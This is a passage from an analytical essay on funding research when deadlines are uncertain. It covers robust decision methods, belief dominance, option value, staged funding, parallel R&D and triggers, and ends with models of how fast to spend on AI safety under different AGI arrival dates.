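1. The people involved list their aims, the available actions and the main uncertainties, and agree on a model that connects them. The funder wants as much value as possible before the deadline, and treats both the deadline and the slow programme's lead time as uncertain.
2. Analysts run each plan through a large number of possible futures. Every deadline from year 1 to year 80, paired with every lead time from 5 to 30 years, makes 2,080 futures.
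3. They look for the conditions that separate success from failure. The slow programme fails when its lead time is longer than the deadline. With dozens of uncertain inputs, the pattern is harder to see, and analysts use statistical algorithms to find it.
4. They compare what each plan gains and loses under those conditions, and work out how likely failure would have to be to change the choice. For the funder the answer is again about two thirds, provided the quick programme finishes in time.
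5. They use the weaknesses they have found to design better plans, often with warning signs and preset responses, and test those in turn.

The slow programme finishes in time in 79% of the 2,080 futures, but this apparent robustness depends on which futures the funder chose to include. The figure would have been 45% if the funder had stopped at year 30 instead of year 80, so neither figure is a probability. Analysts who favour the plan that does well in the most futures are therefore weighting the futures without saying so. They can avoid this problem by asking directly how likely failure would have to be to change their choice.

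*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates the method with a choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The original analysts compared four policies (taxes, subsidies, both and neither) in 1,611 futures, using an economic model with 30 uncertain inputs. Subsidies alone and doing nothing consistently did worse than the other two. Taxes alone were best when climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best in most other conditions. Where taxes alone were better, the combination was only slightly worse. The analysts then ran a computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none. That is a stronger test than checking a few hand-picked scenarios, though it can't reveal a fault in the model itself.

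Users of the method still have to choose a measure of robustness, and different measures can rank the same plans differently. Helgeson observes that applied methods of this kind often have no clear decision rule, because most of their advice is about how to set up the decision. In one of the paper's examples, planners ask whether Boston's reservoirs can meet demand with 95% reliability, and work backwards to the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the reservoirs would fall short. Climate scientists then have to estimate only the chance that the region becomes too dry.

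A funder could likewise ask forecasters only for the chance that the deadline falls before year 10. People who disagree about the rest of the distribution may disagree less about that number. But Helgeson warns that a cutoff chosen for one plan may suit another badly. Year 10 is the right cutoff for the slow programme, but the quick one needs a cutoff at year 2.

### Belief dominance

Belief dominance lets the parties eliminate bad options before they agree on probabilities or on a rule for choosing. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, define it for a set of beliefs, each a probability distribution that someone involved finds plausible. One option dominates another if its expected value is at least as high under every belief and higher under at least one. The funder discards every dominated option.

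To show how this works for timing, we bring back the middle programme from the earlier example, which takes 5 years and is worth 2. The table gives expected values for exponential distributions with different medians.

| Adviser's median | Slow programme | Middle programme | Quick programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 2.75 | 1.92 | 0.98 |
| 20 years | 2.12 | 1.68 | 0.93 |
| 5 years | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
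| 2 years (joins later) | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The first three advisers' forecasts differ by a factor of 16, but the middle programme beats the quick one under all of them. The advisers can therefore reject the quick programme without discussing dates further. They still can't choose between the slow and middle programmes, because the 5-year adviser disagrees with the other two about which is better.

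The middle programme also beats the quick one under any weighted average of the three forecasts, so the advisers needn't agree on how much to trust each other. Baker and colleagues prove that whether options are ranked by maximin, minimax regret or averaging, at least one of the best always survives this first cut.

### A test on energy research

Baker and colleagues applied the method to public spending on five energy technologies: solar power, nuclear fission, carbon capture, liquid biofuels and electricity from biomass. Each could receive low, medium or high funding, so there were 243 possible portfolios. Teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and the Italian research foundation FEEM had separately asked experts how funding would affect each technology's future cost and efficiency, and the three sets of answers conflicted.

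The study used an economic model to estimate the cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C for 1,000 combinations of future costs and efficiencies. It weighted those estimates by each team's probabilities and added four times the cost of the research, to allow for what else the money could have achieved. This gave every portfolio three expected costs, one for each team.

Baker and colleagues report that only 13 of the 243 portfolios survived. All 13 give high funding to electricity from biomass, and none gives low funding to nuclear power, so people who disagreed about which team to believe could still agree on those two points. Baker and colleagues call a choice that appears in every surviving portfolio a core choice.

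The decision rules led to different choices about the rest. The table shows the portfolios that three of the rules select and each portfolio's regret under each team's beliefs, in billions of dollars, calculated from the study's costs.

| Rule and portfolio | Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | Biomass electricity | Carbon capture | Harvard | FEEM | UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: 12 | High | Medium | Low | High | High | 0 | 0 | 4,861 |
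| Minimax regret: 5 | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | 188 | 1,416 | 1,020 |
| Equal weighting: 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | 481 | 1,687 | 71 |

FEEM's expected costs are the highest of the three for every surviving portfolio, so maximin amounts to using FEEM's figures alone. It selects portfolio 12, which is also the best on Harvard's figures but costs almost a third more than the best alternative if UMass is right. Minimax regret avoids any loss that large. It selects portfolio 5, but only narrowly, because portfolio 5's greatest regret is just 25 billion dollars below portfolio 4's 1,441 billion.

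Baker and colleagues also tried 5,150 weightings of the three teams. Medium funding for nuclear power was in the best portfolio for 98% of them. The best level of funding for solar power varied much more. It was low for 59% of the weightings, high for 30% and medium for 11%. High funding for biofuels was in the best portfolio for only 16% of the weightings but in one of the top three for 79%, so it is often a good second choice. More research into the prospects of solar power and biofuels could therefore change the decision, whereas more research into biomass electricity probably wouldn't.

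The study's list of 13 surviving portfolios is inconsistent with the costs printed in the accepted manuscript. Under all three sets of beliefs, portfolio 1 is cheaper than portfolio 6, portfolio 2 is cheaper than portfolio 8, and portfolio 12 is cheaper than portfolio 7. Portfolios 6, 7 and 8 should therefore have dropped out. The findings about biomass electricity and nuclear power also hold for the remaining ten.

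### When beliefs are dropped or added

A core choice stays in the core if the parties later rule out some of the beliefs. A portfolio that was worse under all three teams' beliefs is still worse under any two of them, so, exact ties aside, no discarded portfolio can return to the list. A choice that was in every surviving portfolio is therefore in every portfolio that remains. The parties can fund the core choices immediately and keep studying the others.

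New beliefs can undo this, because a discarded portfolio might be the best one under a belief that nobody had considered, and it may lack a core choice. Suppose a fourth adviser gives the funder a forecast with a median of 2 years. The quick programme, which the first three advisers had rejected, is the best programme under that forecast and has to go back on the list. Before acting on what the advisers agree on, a funder should therefore make sure that their forecasts include the shortest and longest timelines that informed people hold.

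The energy experts disagreed about cost and performance, not dates, so their answers give no evidence about how much common ground would remain among people whose deadlines differed by a factor of five or ten. The funder can still use the method by replacing the three teams' beliefs with deadline forecasts, and the reasoning about dropping and adding beliefs still applies.

Advisers may well have less common ground when they disagree about timing. Under any team's beliefs, each surviving energy portfolio costs at most about a third more than the best one, whereas an early deadline can eliminate a programme's whole value. A shorter timeline also reduces the value of every long programme, so advisers who disagree about dates will tend to disagree about all of those programmes. In the funder's example, the first three advisers could agree on a programme to reject but not on one to fund.

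### Averaging the forecasts

A Bayesian may see little need for any of these rules. On this view, a funder who doesn't know which adviser to believe should give each a weight, average the forecasts and choose the option with the highest expected value. With equal weights on the medians of 5, 20 and 80 years, the slow programme is worth 1.87, the middle one 1.53 and the quick one 0.89. The middle programme would become the better choice only if the 5-year adviser had at least about 72% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two.

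Some economists reply that people may reasonably treat disputed odds differently from known ones. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis, in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, explain that many people will accept a lower expected value in return for known probabilities, a preference called ambiguity aversion. The standard axioms behind expected value rule out this preference, and although other sets allow it, there is no general agreement on which decision rule should follow from them. They call maximin an extreme form of ambiguity aversion because it gives no weight to how plausible each belief is.

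Less extreme rules average the forecasts but count poor results more heavily. In Baker and colleagues' energy study, one such rule selects portfolio 2 when aversion is low, as equal weighting does. As aversion rises, the selection changes to portfolios 4, 5 and 13 in turn, and finally to portfolio 12, which maximin also selects. Someone who objects to averaging therefore still has to decide how averse to be.

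A more practical objection is that the parties may disagree about the weights as much as they did about the forecasts. But they may not need to agree exactly. By the energy study's figures, portfolio 2 has a lower average cost than portfolio 12 as long as UMass gets more than about 18% of the weight and the other two teams split the rest equally. Someone who gives UMass 25% of the weight and someone who gives it 60% can therefore both prefer portfolio 2.

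If some of their weights are above 18% and others are below it, averaging settles the choice only when someone has the authority to set the weights. A single funder has that authority over their own budget, but a group of governments usually doesn't. The governments may make more progress by funding the core choices and negotiating over the rest than by arguing about whose experts should count for more.

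## Theory: when to continue, hedge or switch

Most of the calculations so far treat the funder's choice as final, but it rarely is. A funder can stop a programme after a bad year, keep a second team going in case the first fails, or hold the money back until the timeline is clearer. Any of these can reduce the loss from a mistake about timing, but each has drawbacks.

### What it is worth to find out

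Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall in year 5 or year 20. The slow programme still takes ten years and is worth 3, while the quick one takes two years and is worth 1. A funder who must choose now and stick to it should pick the slow one, which is worth 1.5 on average. If the funder could learn the date first, they would pick the quick programme for a year-5 deadline and the slow one for a year-20 deadline, for an average of 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.5.

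Real forecasts are worth less than perfect ones. If forecasters name the right date 80% of the time, their advice is worth 0.2. If they are right two thirds of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because the slow programme is still at least as good a bet when they name year 5.

Now suppose the funder learns the true timeline after a year, whatever it does. The first year of either programme is cheap planning, but switching costs a tenth of the budget in redundancy pay, retraining and equipment that the other team can't use. Losing a tenth of the budget reduces the result by a tenth.

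| Plan | Deadline in year 5 | Deadline in year 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick programme, no switching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow programme, no switching | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Start quick, switch if the deadline is year 20 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.85 |
| Start slow, switch if the deadline is year 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Hold the money for a year, then choose | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. For a funder who starts with the slow programme, being able to switch is worth 0.45. It also narrows the gap between starting slow and starting quick from 0.5 to 0.1, so the first choice matters less. But the news has to come by year 3, because the quick programme must start by then to finish by year 5. If the news comes in year 4, starting slow is worth only 1.5 again.

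Holding the money does best in this table because the news arrives even if no work is funded, and both programmes can start a year late and still finish in time. Often neither condition holds. If the early deadline were two and a half years away instead of five, a quick programme that started a year late would miss it. Much of what a funder needs to know also comes only from doing the work. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more valuable.

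### Why a switch should wait

Dixit and Pindyck's *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* compares a company's opportunity to invest to a financial call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something. A company that makes an investment it can't undo gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count that loss as part of the cost. The textbook rule of investing whenever expected benefits exceed expected costs leaves this out. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a company may do best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

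The same reasoning applies to changing programmes. Let P be the probability that the deadline falls in year 5. A funder already running the slow programme can expect 3 × (1 − P) from staying with it and 0.9 from switching, so should switch if P is above 70%. A funder already running the quick programme can expect 1 from staying and 2.7 × (1 − P) from switching, so should switch if P is below 63%. Between 63% and 70%, each should keep its current programme, even though both have the same information. Economists call this dependence on past choices hysteresis.

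If more news is coming, the funder should wait longer before switching. Suppose P has risen to 72%. Switching from the slow programme to the quick one now looks slightly better than staying, with an expected value of 0.90 against 0.84. But if the funder will learn the true deadline in a year, with time left for the quick programme, waiting has an expected value of 1.49. Switching at once, and paying another tenth of the budget to switch back if the deadline turns out to be year 20, has an expected value of 1.32. So while useful news is still coming, the alternative has to be better by more than the switching cost. At year 3 the funder can wait no longer and must decide on the current odds.

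One campaigner for a pause in AI development complains that people in AI safety drop projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that usually turns out to be worse. The time spent searching counts against switching, especially for someone who believes time is short.

### Paying for research in stages

A funder can also arrange the spending so that stopping loses little money. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models a project that a funder pays for in stages. The project yields nothing until the last stage is complete, but each stage reveals more about what the result will be worth, and the funder can stop at any point.

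Suppose the first stage of a project costs 1, the second costs 6, and the finished result is worth 5 on average. A funder who commits to both stages at the start loses 2 on average. But suppose the first stage will show whether the result is worth about 10 or about 0, with even odds. The funder can then pay 1 for the first stage, stop if the result is worth about 0, and otherwise pay 6 more for a result worth about 10. The staged project gains 1 on average, so it makes sense to start even though the funder has an even chance of abandoning it.

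Roberts and Weitzman derived a general rule for when to continue. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over the cases in which it is at least μ. The rule assumes that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. The table applies it to a project that would cost 1 to finish.

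| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.04 |

Without uncertainty, this is the ordinary rule that benefits should cover costs. When uncertainty is high, the funder should pay for another stage even if the finished result would probably do harm, because they would stop before finishing anything harmful and would keep the chance of a very good outcome.

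Weitzman, Newey and Rabin used the rule in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* to ask whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. In 1980 they put its cost at $44 a barrel, when oil cost $30. They estimated that $10 billion would build three to five full-sized plants and settle most of what anyone could learn about the true cost. They calculated that the programme was worth starting if coal fuel was expected to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil in 1990. The gap would shrink to $11 if the real price of oil rose by about 1.5% to 3.2% a year, depending on how much of the cost of coal fuel rose with it. They recommended going ahead, although they thought coal fuel would probably not prove worthwhile.

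They also advised the government to drop the programme if expectations merely stayed the same for some time. The acceptable gap falls as the government spends the money, because less uncertainty remains and a pleasant surprise becomes less likely. A gap of $9 would justify starting the programme. If the gap were still $9 after the government had spent $2 billion, the limit would have fallen to $8.80 and the government should end the programme.

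The rule does not fully address timing. Weitzman and colleagues describe their model as essentially timeless because it leaves out how fast to work and when to begin. An exploratory stage that costs little money may still take two years, which a funder with a near deadline may not have.

### Money already spent

In Roberts and Weitzman's rule, C includes only the remaining cost. Money already spent is gone whether the funder continues or stops, so it isn't a reason to do either. Experiments on sunk costs suggest that people find it hard to ignore past spending.

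Steady progress makes the case for continuing a slow programme much less sensitive to errors about the deadline, because it reduces the work left to do. By the break-even rule for exponential deadlines, the slow programme is the better choice at the outset if the median deadline is more than 5.05 years away. After four years of steady progress it needs only six more, and the break-even median falls to 2.5 years. After six years of progress, the break-even median is 1.3 years. From year 8 onwards, the slow programme needs no more time than the quick one and is worth three times as much, so no forecast of the deadline could justify a switch.

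If the first four years have produced nothing and ten years of work remain, the break-even median is still 5.05 years. The funder has spent the same money in both cases, so the funder should ask the team how much work is left.

### What a delay reveals

A late programme may be unlucky, or it may be harder than expected. Suppose the funder can't tell at the start whether a problem takes 10 years on average or 40, and gives each even odds. Suppose also that in either case the chance of success is the same every year, as it might be in a search for a lucky discovery. The expected time to success is then 25 years.

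Ten years pass without success. The chance of that was 37% if the problem is the easier kind and 78% if it is the harder kind, so the probability that it is the easier kind has fallen from 50% to 37 / (37 + 78), or 32%. The expected time remaining is now 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 40, or about 30 years, up from 25 years at the start.

Whether the funder should stop depends on what success is worth compared with a year's spending. The average rate of success starts at 6.25% a year and falls to 4.9% after ten years. If success is worth 20 times the yearly cost, the funder needs a rate of at least 5% and should stop after a little over nine years. The funder should never start if success is worth less than 16 times the yearly cost, and should never stop if it is worth more than 40 times, because the rate can't fall below the harder problem's 2.5%. A funder can work this out before the programme begins,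 while nobody's career depends on the answer.

The delay counts against the programme because it makes the harder case more likely. If the funder had known from the start that the average was 25 years, they would have learned nothing from ten years without success, and the expected wait would still be 25 years. If a supplier delivers a machine two years late, the schedule slips by two years, but the funder has little reason to think the remaining research is harder. When a programme passes through known stages, it helps to compare how long each stage took with how long the team predicted it would take. If the first three of ten stages each took twice as long as planned, the other seven may well do the same.

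The deadline set by a rival technology can also move later as years pass without it. If the funder thinks the rival will take either 10 or 40 years on average, with even odds, then after ten years without it the expected further wait rises from 25 years to about 30, by the same arithmetic. So a programme may fall behind its own schedule and still have as good a chance of finishing in time as it had at the start.

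### Several routes at once

If nobody knows which approach will work, a funder can try several. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for this strongest when the advance sought is large, the best route is unclear and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks a later example of Nelson's about a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. The developer can build several prototypes at once and finish the best, or build them one at a time until a good one turns up. The table gives average costs in millions of dollars, and the last two columns include a charge for each month the air force waits.

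| Strategy | Development cost | Months | Total if a month costs $1 million | Total if a month costs $0.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 | 107.4 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 | 103.2 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 | 104.7 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 | 100.1 |

Building two prototypes at once is both faster and cheaper than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option in the last row, building prototypes one at a time, which is the cheapest and slowest way to get an aircraft.

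The choice between them depends on how urgent the aircraft is. Building three at once is the best of these strategies if a month's delay costs $1 million, but building one at a time is better if it costs less than about $0.5 million. A twofold error in the value of time is therefore enough to change the choice, though the loss is small. An air force that builds three at once loses less than 5% even if a month is really worth only $0.3 million.

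In the best-known case, US authorities in 1942 backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. They took four into production. Scherer reports that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separation by centrifuge looked like one of the two best methods, but it proved intractable, and its production plant was cancelled eleven months later. A funder backing only the favourite might have chosen the centrifuge. However, this was a wartime project with an enormous budget, and Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely funders use parallel paths.

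Just splitting the budget between programmes doesn't bring the same benefit. With even odds of a deadline in year 5 or year 20, an equal split between the funder's two programmes is worth 1.25, less than the 1.5 from funding the slow programme alone. Nelson's developer gains from parallel work by dropping the losers early. The funder could do something similar by starting the slow programme and keeping a small team on standby for the quick one during the first year, which would remove the cost of switching. Using the earlier table's figures, this is worthwhile if the standby team costs less than 2.5% of the budget.

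### Doing the short work first

Some people in AI safety argue that researchers should start with the work suited to short timelines, because it has to happen now if powerful AI is coming soon, while work suited to long timelines can wait with little loss if AI is a long way off. Researchers would then turn to the long-timeline work later, if time remains. They add that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one is easier than the reverse, because someone who learns that AI is far away has time to make a new plan.

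The funder's numbers partly support this. Suppose the funder has money for both programmes but only one team, which must do them in turn. If the deadline is equally likely to fall in year 5 or year 20, doing the quick programme first is worth 2.5 on average, and doing the slow one first is worth 2. If the deadline is exponentially distributed with a median of 20 years, doing the quick one first is still better, by 2.91 to 2.78. Doing the slow one first is better only if it is worth more than about 5.8 times as much as the quick one.

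But the argument depends on a late deadline leaving enough time for both programmes. If the two possible deadlines are year 5 and year 11, a team that spends the first two years on the quick programme can't finish the slow one until year 12, so it misses even the later deadline. Doing the quick programme first is then worth 1, compared with 1.5 for doing the slow one first.

The main objection to the rule is that some work takes many years of sequential steps, and more money at the end can't speed it up. Students must train before they can supervise students of their own, and governments may need to trust each other over a small agreement before they will sign a large one. Starting late also harms work that grows by compounding. A research field that doubles in size every five years will be half as large at any later date if it starts five years late. Cotton-Barratt's second model also relies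 on this effect.

If people apply the rule repeatedly, the slow programme may also never start. With a constant yearly risk, the reason for delay is the same every year, so each new quick proposal can go first. Someone who means to do long work later needs a date by which to begin it. For a ten-year programme and a possible deadline in year 20, that date is year 10 at the latest, and earlier if the programme might take longer than ten years.

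There is still a good reason to postpone some long-term research. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* argues that researchers planning for longer timelines have to speculate about how people will be developing AI by then, which may be quite different from now. It describes a master's degree as a more flexible option because it will be useful in many long-timeline scenarios. This suggests splitting long programmes rather than postponing all of their parts. Training, recruiting and building trust take years and stay useful under many conditions, so they are worth starting early, alongside work aimed at short timelines. Delay does less harm to research that depends on the details of future systems.

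### Triggers set in advance

A funder who plans to revisit the choice has to decide what would justify changing it. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news or overreact to a single headline.

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a method of this kind for water management, where a dyke built today may be too low in 50 years. A planner works out each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting the plan's objectives. The action's sell-by date is when those conditions arrive, which differs between scenarios. The planner then draws a map, like a metro map, of the actions that could follow one another. In an example map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Two of the possible replacements would last a century in every scenario, one would last only about five years, and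 one would last except in a particular scenario.

To know when to switch, the planner chooses facts to monitor, called signposts, and the values that set off an action agreed in advance, called triggers. Haasnoot and colleagues think approximate sell-by dates are enough, for instance knowing that a tipping point will come in about 50 years, and between 40 and 60. That tolerance makes the method attractive when forecasts are poor, but an error of threefold or more would be far outside this range.

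For the funder's slow programme, the signpost could be the probability that the deadline will fall in year 5, and the trigger a rise above 70%. The trigger must also leave time to act. If reorganising the team takes six months, the funder has to decide by the middle of year 3 for the quick programme to finish by year 5. The funder could therefore make the final decision at a review at the end of year 2, and use any earlier reviews to gather evidence.

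Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands and concluded that it deserved further testing. They acknowledge that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works. A real test would require running a second plan in parallel, which isn't possible in a river delta.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to AI policy, sorting measures by how much they depend on timelines. They think technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of AI capabilities and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an entirely different route. Other measures, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if timelines are short, while a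 wait-and-see policy on jobs, for example, makes sense only if they are longer.

Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their "robust" preparations would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. A measure can be useful if AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050 and still be useless if it arrives in 2027. A funder should therefore ask how soon any supposedly robust programme would produce something usable, just as they would for the slow programme.

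They also match the timing of action to the kind of evidence available:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, before companies release them, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because these take years to mature and stopping and starting is costly.
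- Help for workers can respond to job losses and wage changes as they appear, provided governments have already built the systems to deliver it.

The advice on research support is consistent with the switching calculation, which implies that a funder should ignore small changes in a forecast. But the advice goes too far if it means that no forecast should ever end a research programme. Once a deadline within five years becomes very likely, a funder has little reason to fund a 20-year programme that can't produce anything useful along the way.

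Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios when certain triggers occur, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against letting such indicators set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that people dispute their significance once AI crosses them.

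People can disagree about whether the software trigger has been met. Greenblatt's spring 2026 post for Redwood Research reported that AIs could often complete massive software tasks if the results were easy to verify. One reader might conclude that this met the trigger, while another might object that most real projects are harder to check. A funder can reduce such disputes by naming the test, the pass mark and the judge beforehand.

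The two pieces of advice are compatible if crossing a threshold requires planners to reconsider but does not dictate their decision. That suits a government with many aims, but it is weak protection against delay, since a committee can reconsider a programme every year and never end it. A research funder has a narrower choice and can commit to more. It could agree that once the threshold is crossed, the programme will stop by a set date unless its backers show that it can still finish in time or that its partial results would be worth more than the alternative.

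## Numerical models of AI safety spending under different arrival dates

A funder with an endowment, unlike the fixed-budget funder considered so far, must decide how fast to spend its money as well as what to spend it on. Money saved for later may come too late to help if AGI is close, but if AGI is far off, money spent now can't grow, and some of the research it buys will be out of date before anyone needs it.

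*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model of this choice. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risk from AI and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can spend money on research into making AI safe or on influencing the people who build it, and invests the rest.

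### How the model works

Three equations track the funder's money M, research R and influence I. If the funder spends x on research and y on influence, in millions of dollars a year, Cook's default figures give:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Each line gives a yearly rate of change. Unspent money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The 20% is roughly how fast money had been flowing into effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and 8.5% is a typical stock-market return. The exponent of 0.3 on research spending means that doubling a year's spending produces 23% more research. Research loses 3% of its value a year and influence loses 25%, so influence halves in under three years. Having influence makes it easier to gain more, but c, which measures how much influence a dollar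 buys, falls as other groups compete for AI developers' attention. Cook set c at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, with an eventual floor of 0.02.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

This formula makes them imperfect substitutes, so a funder with excellent research and no influence over AI companies is poorly prepared. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment then follows an S-shaped curve:

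Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Extra work raises the chance of success a great deal in the steep middle of the curve, but only a little near the bottom or top, where the curve is flat.

The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the funder's probability distribution for the arrival of AGI. The integral averages the chance of success over all the possible dates. The last term discounts later successes by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless first. Money left over when AGI arrives counts for nothing.

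### Results for three arrival dates

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for median AGI arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, which were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. They paired each date with three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived immediately, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard.

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

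| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5–6.5% (1.55%) |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 15% would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. The spending rates are approximate. Cook and Corlouer give 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places for the hard problem with a 2050 median. All the rates are above the 1–3% a year that they estimated effective altruists were spending on AI risk in 2022.

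Moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2050 makes it 3.5 times as distant. This lowers the best spending rate by a factor of only 1.7 if the problem is easy, but by a factor of five or more if it is hard. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference. A funder with a hard problem starts on the flat part, where a little more work hardly helps. If it has 28 years, it can let its money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part, but if it has only 8, it can't wait and so spends quickly. A harder problem therefore calls for faster spending if the median is 2030 and slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050, and a funder who knows only the date can't tell whether to spend faster or slower.

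### Betting on an unlikely timeline

The best spending schedule sometimes prepares for an arrival date that the funder thinks unlikely, because the money could achieve far more if that date turned out to be right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline is correct.

Suppose a funder thinks AGI has a 75% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving in 2050. If AGI arrives in 2030, spending everything now would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. If it arrives in 2050, saving the money would raise the chance of success from 1% to 30%. Weighted by the probability of each date, spending now adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of success and saving adds 7.25, so the funder should save, even though AGI will probably arrive before the funder can use the money.

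Cook and Corlouer found a bet of this kind in a version of the model with a 2030 median, where they set the immediate chance of success at 0.1%, cut the discount rate to 0.5% and made research a good substitute for influence. Such bets were rare in their results. They require that the funder can reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades, and that influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much.

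The opposite bet is to spend heavily now although AGI is probably decades away. It appears with a 2050 median when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or is rapidly becoming more expensive. The 2026 essay *we need unhobbled donors* argues along similar lines, though without a model, that a dollar spent in 2026 can get things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because politicians are still forming their positions on AI and young people are still choosing careers. In the model's terms, c is falling fast, which would be a reason to spend early even on a long timeline, provided that research can't make up for the missing influence.

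### The loss from planning for the wrong date

The gains in the table show how much better a tailored schedule is than a constant 4% if the funder's forecast is right. They don't measure how much a funder loses by tailoring its schedule to the wrong date.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) calculated that loss for two forecasts, short (median 2027) and medium (median 2039). Measured from 2022, the second median is 3.4 times as far away as the first. The table gives U for each combination at medium difficulty.

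| | Short forecast is right | Medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who follows the medium schedule when the short forecast is right gets 16% less than it could have. The opposite mistake costs 26%, because money spent in a hurry can't grow. (Cook's summary attaches the larger figure to the other mistake, but the worked results and the discussion both support this reading.)

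Either mistake loses far less than the slow programme did, which lost everything when its deadline came early. Research and influence build up year by year in this model, so a funder surprised by early AGI keeps what it has already bought. Cook's figures also assume that the funder never corrects its schedule. A funder that slowed its spending after a few years without AGI would lose less than 26%.

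Of these two schedules, the short one has the higher expected value only if the short forecast has more than a 56% chance of being right. The medium one is better under both maximin and minimax regret. At even odds, learning which forecast was right would improve the expected result by at most 10%, and by less if the funder could follow a schedule designed for a mixture of the two forecasts. Cook likewise found that a funder whose confidence in the short forecast moves from 40% to 60% gains very little by changing its schedule.

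A donor in 2022 had even less need to decide between the two forecasts. As Cook pointed out, actual spending was well below the best rate under the medium forecast, so spending more would have been an improvement under either one.

### One rule for many timelines

In November 2022 Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for nearly all the inputs, including the arrival date, and recorded how well a plan did. The best constant rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards.

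These rates are near the bottom of the 5–35% range for individual forecasts, partly because a funder spending a constant 35% a year would soon have little left, whereas the tailored schedules can start fast and slow down. But even the 8% for the years up to 2030 is far below the 25–35% that suits a 2030 median.

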